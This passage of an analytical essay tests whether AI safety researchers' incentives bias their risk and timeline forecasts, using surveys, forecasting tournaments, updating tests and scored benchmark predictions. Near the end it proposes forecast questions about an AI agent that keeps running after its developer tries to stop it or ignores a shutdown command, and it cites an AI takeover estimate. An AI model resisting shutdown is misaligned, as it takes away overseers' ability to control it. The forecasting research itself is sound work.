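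A defender of AI safety can point out that people with no safety career sharply revised their timelines within about a year, so a safety salary isn't needed to explain a large revision towards faster AI. A critic can reply that the same news didn't raise these people's risk estimates, so a safety researcher whose estimate jumped in 2023 needs some further reason, such as evidence that AI is hard to control. The challenge is fair, but the surveys have no group of safety staff for comparison. AI researchers aren't neutral judges either, since it is convenient for people who build AI to believe that it will soon be powerful without being more dangerous.

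The surveys could also have missed a real change. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, so the true mean could have risen by about four points without the comparison showing it. The fall in the mean for extremely bad outcomes, from 14% to 9%, is based on many more answers. But the average probability for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so this doesn't mean that researchers became optimists.

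The share of researchers who were extremely worried also changed while the median stayed the same. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found that the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance tripled between 2016 and 2022. In 2023 only one researcher in ten gave it at least a 25% chance, so the share at 50% had probably fallen. Extreme worry therefore seems to have spread before ChatGPT and shrunk after it, whereas it should have grown after ChatGPT if frightening headlines simply drove the estimates. But each survey reached different people, so the results can't show how many researchers changed their minds.

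### A panel that answered the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, avoids that problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to survey them every month through 2028. When the panel started, about a quarter of its industry experts worked at five leading AI companies. Panellists also give written reasons for their answers, so a tester can check whether someone who changed their estimate had noticed the news.

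Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first question that the panel answered twice. The question was how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade, while electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided their probability among the levels, and the institute calculated an average level for each group.

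| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times. Superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI, changed their estimates almost twice as much as the experts did. If professional interest made people seize on signs that AI matters, the experts should have changed theirs more.

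A simpler explanation, however, is that superforecasters started with lower estimates, so the same nine months of progress probably surprised them more. Their gap with the experts shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17, as we would expect if the experts had already anticipated much of the news. A critic could say that the experts' interests had inflated their first estimates and left them less room to rise. A year of disappointing progress would help distinguish the two explanations, because experts who are simply well informed should lower their estimates as readily as they raised them.

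The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. About 15% of the matched panellists raised their estimates by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so many individual changes cancelled out. That spread implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. The observed difference is 0.19 points, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.26 even if all 60 original superforecasters answered twice.

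The scale also measures impact, not danger. A cure for every cancer and a war fought by machines could both score 9. The superforecasters raised their impact forecast the most but were also the most hopeful group. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. So the result is some evidence about whether people in AI exaggerate its importance, but very little about whether people in AI safety exaggerate its risk.

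The panel's mid-2026 questions about catastrophe would make a better test if the institute repeated them and timed the surveys around major releases. On 8 May 2026, three days before the impact survey closed, the evaluator METR published results for Anthropic's Mythos model. The model could already do software tasks about as long as the panel had expected for the end of the year. If the results had come out halfway through the survey, the institute could have compared people who answered before them with people who answered after.

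### When a revision is predictable

A researcher who expects to be more worried after seeing next year's models should be more worried already. In a May 2023 essay, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith described people becoming much more afraid of AI each time a better model appeared, and said he had reacted this way to some extent himself. People who had already expected AI to improve should not have changed their risk estimates much when a new model appeared.

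His argument implies that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone whose estimate is 20% should think it at most 25% likely that it will ever reach 80%. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who helped draft California's AI safety bill SB 1047, went from 20% to 80% between 2021 and 2023, according to a Wikipedia list that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces. One such rise doesn't prove bias, because events with a 25% chance are common. If many people's estimates rose this much, and few fell from 20% to almost nothing, something would be wrong with the estimates.

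That wouldn't show which estimate was wrong. Carlsmith was warning people who put the risk too low and then had to keep raising it. A critic of AI safety would say the later numbers in the same series were too high.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, provide a second check. They compare how much a person's estimate moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. For successive probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the two quantities are

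$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2$$

$$\text{uncertainty removed} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_n(1-p_n)$$

On average, a rational person's beliefs move as much as her uncertainty falls. Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news, and someone who becomes certain after her beliefs have moved very little is probably underreacting.

For example, suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks only a breakthrough in controlling AI would rule it out. She gives that breakthrough a one-in-five chance each year. Each year without one should raise her estimate a little, and after three such years her four estimates are 10%, 12.5%, 15.6% and 19.5%. The squares of the three steps add up to 0.003. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 to 0.195 × 0.805 = 0.157, which counts as a reduction of −0.067. The table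 also shows the other ways the three years could have gone.

| Breakthrough | Chance | Four estimates | Movement | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 10%, 12.5%, 15.6%, 19.5% | 0.003 | −0.067 |
| First year | 20% | 10%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Second year | 16% | 10%, 12.5%, 0%, 0% | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Third year | 13% | 10%, 12.5%, 15.6%, 0% | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| Average | | 10% each time | 0.010 | 0.010 |

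This researcher is perfectly rational, yet her estimate is more likely than not to rise three years in a row. A steady rise is therefore suspicious but not conclusive, and it becomes more suspicious the longer it lasts. Ten years of rises would take her estimate to 93%, and the chance of that is only 11%.

A hundred researchers who think AI lacks the same breakthrough would all raise their risk estimates if it arrived, so they would count as roughly one observation. A test therefore needs many separate questions more than many people. Forecasts of benchmark results, cyberattacks and new laws would work, as long as the same forecasters revise them several times.

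Augenblick and Rabin say their method detects people who swing back and forth better than people who drift in one direction, and that a handful of estimates from one person is almost never enough to rule out rational behaviour. Starting from 10%, someone would have to swing between 10% and 30% about 40 times before a tester could rule it out from the numbers alone. They suggest that another test would probably detect motivated belief better when the tester knows which estimate people would like to hold. A tester who thinks funders favour 20% can check whether estimates above 20% tend to fall and estimates below it tend to rise. Careless answers would produce some of that pattern too, since an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one.

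Even people with no stake in the outcome fail these tests. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters' predictions of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A safety researcher who reacts strongly to a minor alarming benchmark and barely responds to a major reassuring result may just be making these common mistakes. The tester has to compare reactions to alarming and reassuring news of equal strength, then check whether people without a stake show the same gap.

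### Researchers who changed their minds in public

The best-documented revisions by people with a stake in alarm about AI come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists dated forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. Each entry is the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task.

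| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their estimates to later dates in the months after *AI 2027* made them famous for early ones. Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland first revised his estimate after the group corrected errors in its forecasting model. Mocking headlines followed, and several exaggerated the changes by comparing the scenario's 2027 date with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when he published the scenario, so a tester who relied on those headlines would have overestimated how far he moved.

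This is evidence, though weaker than it looks, against the idea that people with a stake in alarm ignore reassuring news. AGI in 2030 is hardly less frightening than AGI in 2028, and admitting slower progress also helps a forecaster's reputation for honesty. In its posts about these changes, the group revises its dates but doesn't say whether the chance of catastrophe fell too. It should have fallen a little if more time to prepare makes people safer.

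The revisions went the other way in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It cited new models, a faster trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose the model's inputs, and said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing. They also began to assume that only technical limits would slow AI down, so the August dates are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

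Kokotajlo's median moved earlier in four consecutive revisions between 2018 and 2022, and later in four consecutive revisions between February 2025 and January 2026. These streaks suggest that he adjusts too slowly, taking several revisions to fully account for the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin's test can't confirm this, because it applies to probabilities, not median years. But he seems slow to adjust in both directions, whereas we would expect someone whose job depends on alarm to be slow only when the news is reassuring.

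Others in the field also moved their estimates later in 2025. One AI safety researcher moved his median date for AI fully automating AI research from about January 2032 to January 2034, though he had partly inferred the earlier date from numbers in an older comment. In January 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He gave no probability, and he attributed the change to his own research, not to news about AI capabilities. His optimism also doesn't conflict with his interests. According to Fortune, he launched the nonprofit LawZero with $30 million to build a safe AI that could keep other AI systems in check, and a donor to LawZero wants to hear both that the danger is serious and that LawZero can fix it.

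Clear cases of people resisting reassuring news are harder to document, because people rarely announce that they haven't changed an estimate. In one possible example, participants in a forecasting exercise expected faster progress on some 2025 benchmarks than AI achieved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much as a result. A critic could call this resistance, but it could equally be the right response to a small miss. The article adds that individual forecasters may still need to update. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 had more reason to reconsider than the others, because their predictions were more aggressive.

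The article also explains why the same result can change two careful people's estimates by different amounts. Some people have long timelines because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, and others because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize. A jump in scores should change the first group's estimates much more than the second's, regardless of what people in either group earn.

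The risk estimates that circulated in 2026 were often too old or too vague to show whether they had changed in response to news. Axios wrote in September that AI had made enormous leaps within a year in autonomy, hacking ability and speeding up AI research. But the estimates it listed included Hinton's familiar range, a figure Amodei had given the year before, and an undated "as high as 20%" from Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company. Evan Hubinger's figure was new to most readers, as was an estimate by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Neither came with an earlier answer to the same question for comparison. Hinton's range had not risen, which suggests that alarming news does not always push well-known numbers up. Some public figures probably settle on a number and repeat it, so their statements are a poor record of what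 they currently believe.

A tester can get better data by asking for estimates before a major release. Each participant would say how likely the new model is to pass some demanding test, and what their risk estimate would be if it passed and if it failed. Someone whose current estimate is 20% and who thinks a pass is 50% likely might answer 25% for a pass and 15% for a failure, which is consistent because the two average to 20%. If she answers 25% and 20%, her current estimate should be 22.5%, and she would raise her stated estimate after a pass but not lower it after a failure. The tester asks again after the results come out. If the model fails and a participant who said she would drop to 15% stays at 20%, she has responded less to reassuring news than she herself said she should. If people who benefit from alarm about AI do this more often than equally worried people who don't, that supports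 the incentive explanation.

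## Were people with a stake in high risk too alarmist in past forecasts?

We can't yet score forecasts of human extinction by 2100, but many people who made them also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and other things whose outcomes we now know. If a stake in high risk makes people more alarmist in general, the errors in their shorter-term forecasts should mostly be overestimates of AI progress and harm.

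### Which way a forecast missed

Most ways of scoring forecasters ignore direction. The usual one, the Brier score, squares the gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Squaring makes too much alarm and too little equally bad. A tester who is looking for bias should keep the sign instead:

$$\text{signed error} = \text{forecast} - \text{outcome}$$

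She words every question so that "yes" is the alarming answer. A positive error therefore means the forecaster was too alarmist. The two forecasters in this table are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's error | Ben's forecast | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a hard coding test this year | Yes | 90% | −10 | 60% | −40 |
| An AI-run cyberattack closes a hospital | No | 40% | +40 | 40% | +40 |
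| A developer loses control of a model | No | 40% | +40 | 10% | +10 |
| Average squared error (Brier score) | | | 0.11 | | 0.11 |
| Average signed error, in points | | | +23 | | +3 |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate, but only Anna's errors lean clearly towards alarm. Three questions are far too few to show that she is biased, since anyone who says 40% will be 40 points too high whenever the event doesn't happen. If her forecasts are typically around 30%, an 80% chance of detecting a consistent ten-point bias towards alarm would require about 165 independent questions.

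Forecasts that are accurate overall can still be biased in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecasters predicted, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

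When two groups answer the same questions, the difference between their signed errors equals the difference between their forecasts, regardless of the outcomes. The more worried group will therefore always look more alarmist than the other. Comparing its forecasts with the outcomes shows whether it was too alarmed. Even this can mislead if AI developments exceeded everyone's forecasts, because a group's forecasts could be inflated and still turn out too low.

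### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the study that prompted the 2023 forum argument about safety workers' incentives. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who made forecasts for years after 2030 also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored better the closer those predictions were. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasoning.

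| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Among both superforecasters and experts, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates. This is weak evidence that more skilful experts were less worried, because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years.

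By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

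The AI questions look very different. This table shows how much probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Too slow |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% | Too slow |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Too slow |
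| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Too slow |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Experts and superforecasters both expected too little AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts had more of a stake in existential risk, since 44% had spent over 200 hours on work related to it in the previous year, compared with 11% of superforecasters. If that work had made the experts exaggerate everything about AI, they should have expected too much progress.

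Suppose a tester had given this result a probability of 0.3 if a stake inflates all judgements about AI and 0.5 if evidence drives them, both invented numbers. The likelihood ratio would be 0.6, which would lower a reader's probability that a stake inflates all judgements from 50% to 38%. The result doesn't deserve much more weight than that, because nobody measured each expert's stake and the pace of AI surprised almost everyone.

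The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other group did. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and favour the experts' view of AI by perhaps 3 to 1. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

Some of the experts' advantage may also be luck. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect fast progress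 in whatever technology they study, a habit that made their forecasts more accurate in AI.

### Scoring since then

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found the same order on the maths and exam benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The forecasters Steinhardt had commissioned in 2021 expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, and it scored 50.3%. A year later, the tournament's AI experts looked better than its superforecasters, but their forecasts were for 2024, so he had to judge them against newer forecasts. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. He advised Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder, and did not consistently overestimate progress, although this covers only two questions.

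A survey of forecasts for 2025 is more useful because most of its respondents were worried about AI. AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and X. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with what happened.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Direction of the miss |
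|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Hacking tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Hard maths (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
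| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too much concern |

These forecasters predicted benchmarks well and showed no general bias towards predicting fast progress. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The forecasters badly overestimated public concern about AI, an easy mistake for people whose friends all worry about it.

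The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would go up, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three went up, so the forecasts were on average 48 percentage points too low. The forecasts implied about a 12% chance of this result, so it isn't a serious failure, but it does count against the idea that worried people exaggerate every sign of danger.

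Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also underestimated AI progress. When their spring 2026 survey opened, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, but Mythos reached 3.1 within weeks. On a competitive programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a score of 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after that survey closed.

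Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by different groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

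Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI safety. He also chose which forecasts to review, so a sceptic might suspect him of picking ones that make worried people look good. But he lists his own misses too, and in the two clearest he expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. For example, as a member of the expert panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

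### Warnings that failed

There are also plenty of forecasts that were too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and four of them had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.
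- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year.
- Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

All four forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, but they are weak evidence about whether AI safety salaries bias forecasts. Musk, Altman and Amodei run companies that attract investors by promising powerful AI, and Hinton was working at Google and not yet warning about extinction. A stake in AI's commercial success would produce the same error as a stake in its danger. The forecasts were also selected for being prominent, and prominent predictions are more likely to be extreme.

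The scenario *AI 2027* is a better example, because the nonprofit that published it exists to warn about such futures. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, so its timeline was somewhat too fast. But its revenue forecast was too low. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

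Forecasts of harm have a worse record. In 1999, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. In November 2014, Musk wrote that AI posed a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or "10 years at most". In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

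These warnings were all too alarming. Yudkowsky made his forecast before he had an institute to fund, so a salary can't explain it. OpenAI was taking a precaution, which can be sensible even when the harm is unlikely. The list leaves out every warning that came true and every reassurance that proved wrong, so nobody can calculate an average error from it.

A fair count would start with a fixed list of people, including sceptics and people with no stake. The tester would collect every forecast with a deadline that these people published between 2015 and 2025. Judges who don't know who made each forecast would decide whether it came true. The tester would also need a rule for assigning probabilities to forecasts that don't state one. For instance, the tester could ask readers who don't yet know the outcome what probability they think the forecaster meant.

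### From capability to catastrophe

Someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill everyone. A stake might affect only the second judgement, which nobody will prove wrong for decades.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that tournament participants who were strongly concerned about AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassment. The tournament's report, quoted in a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, found that the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

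We would see this pattern if a stake distorted only the forecasts that nobody can check. But honest people who disagree about the effects of very powerful AI would also agree about next year's benchmarks. A tester might give the pattern a probability of 0.7 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second, which would move a reader from even odds to 58% for the first. The pattern could also mean that superforecasters are too calm about the distant future, since nobody can check their forecasts about it either.

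In a survey after the tournament, some of the superforecasters and AI experts estimated the risk on the assumption that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. Before being given that assumption, the median superforecaster in this group had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the median AI expert had put it at 2%. With it, the medians were 1% and 6%. About five-sixths of the gap in log-odds remained, so being right about when such AI arrives would settle only a small part of the disagreement. For extinction by 2200, the medians on the same assumption were 3% and 7%.

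The tournament's questions about catastrophe by 2030 won't help much. If no AI catastrophe happens by then, the experts will have given that outcome a 99.65% chance and the superforecasters 99.99%. The likelihood ratio would be 0.997, which would barely change anyone's mind. To be useful, a question must be resolved within a few years, and the two sides must strongly disagree about the answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one way to find such questions, which is to ask experts to map out the events they would find most informative about AI risk.

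To isolate the step from capability to harm, each question should assume the capability and ask only about the harm:

| If this happens | How likely is this? |
|---|---|
| AI can complete week-long hacking tasks 80% of the time | An AI-run cyberattack does at least $10 billion of damage within a year |
| A developer rates a public model as a high biological risk | Investigators trace an outbreak to someone who used such a model within three years |
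| Companies run AI agents for weeks without supervision | An agent keeps running for a week after its developer tries to stop it, within a year |
| AI controls power grids in at least five countries | An AI error in one of them kills at least 50 people within two years |

The tester would score a question about harm only if the capability advance it depends on happens, so a forecaster gains nothing from being right about capabilities. Suppose people with a stake in high risk give these harms a 40% chance on average, and equally well-informed people without one give them 10%. Out of 20 independent scored questions, the first group expects eight harms and the second expects two. If five or more happen, the first group was probably closer, and if fewer happen, the second probably was. This rule has about a 5% chance of picking the wrong group, whichever group's estimate is correct.

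Successful warnings could spoil this test. If worried people persuade power companies to install better safeguards, the blackout they predicted may never happen, and they will look alarmist even though their warning helped prevent it. The tester can reduce this problem by having forecasters also predict near misses, such as an AI agent ignoring a shutdown command until an engineer cuts the power. Independent investigators should decide what counts as a near miss, since companies have a reason to report too few and campaigners too many.
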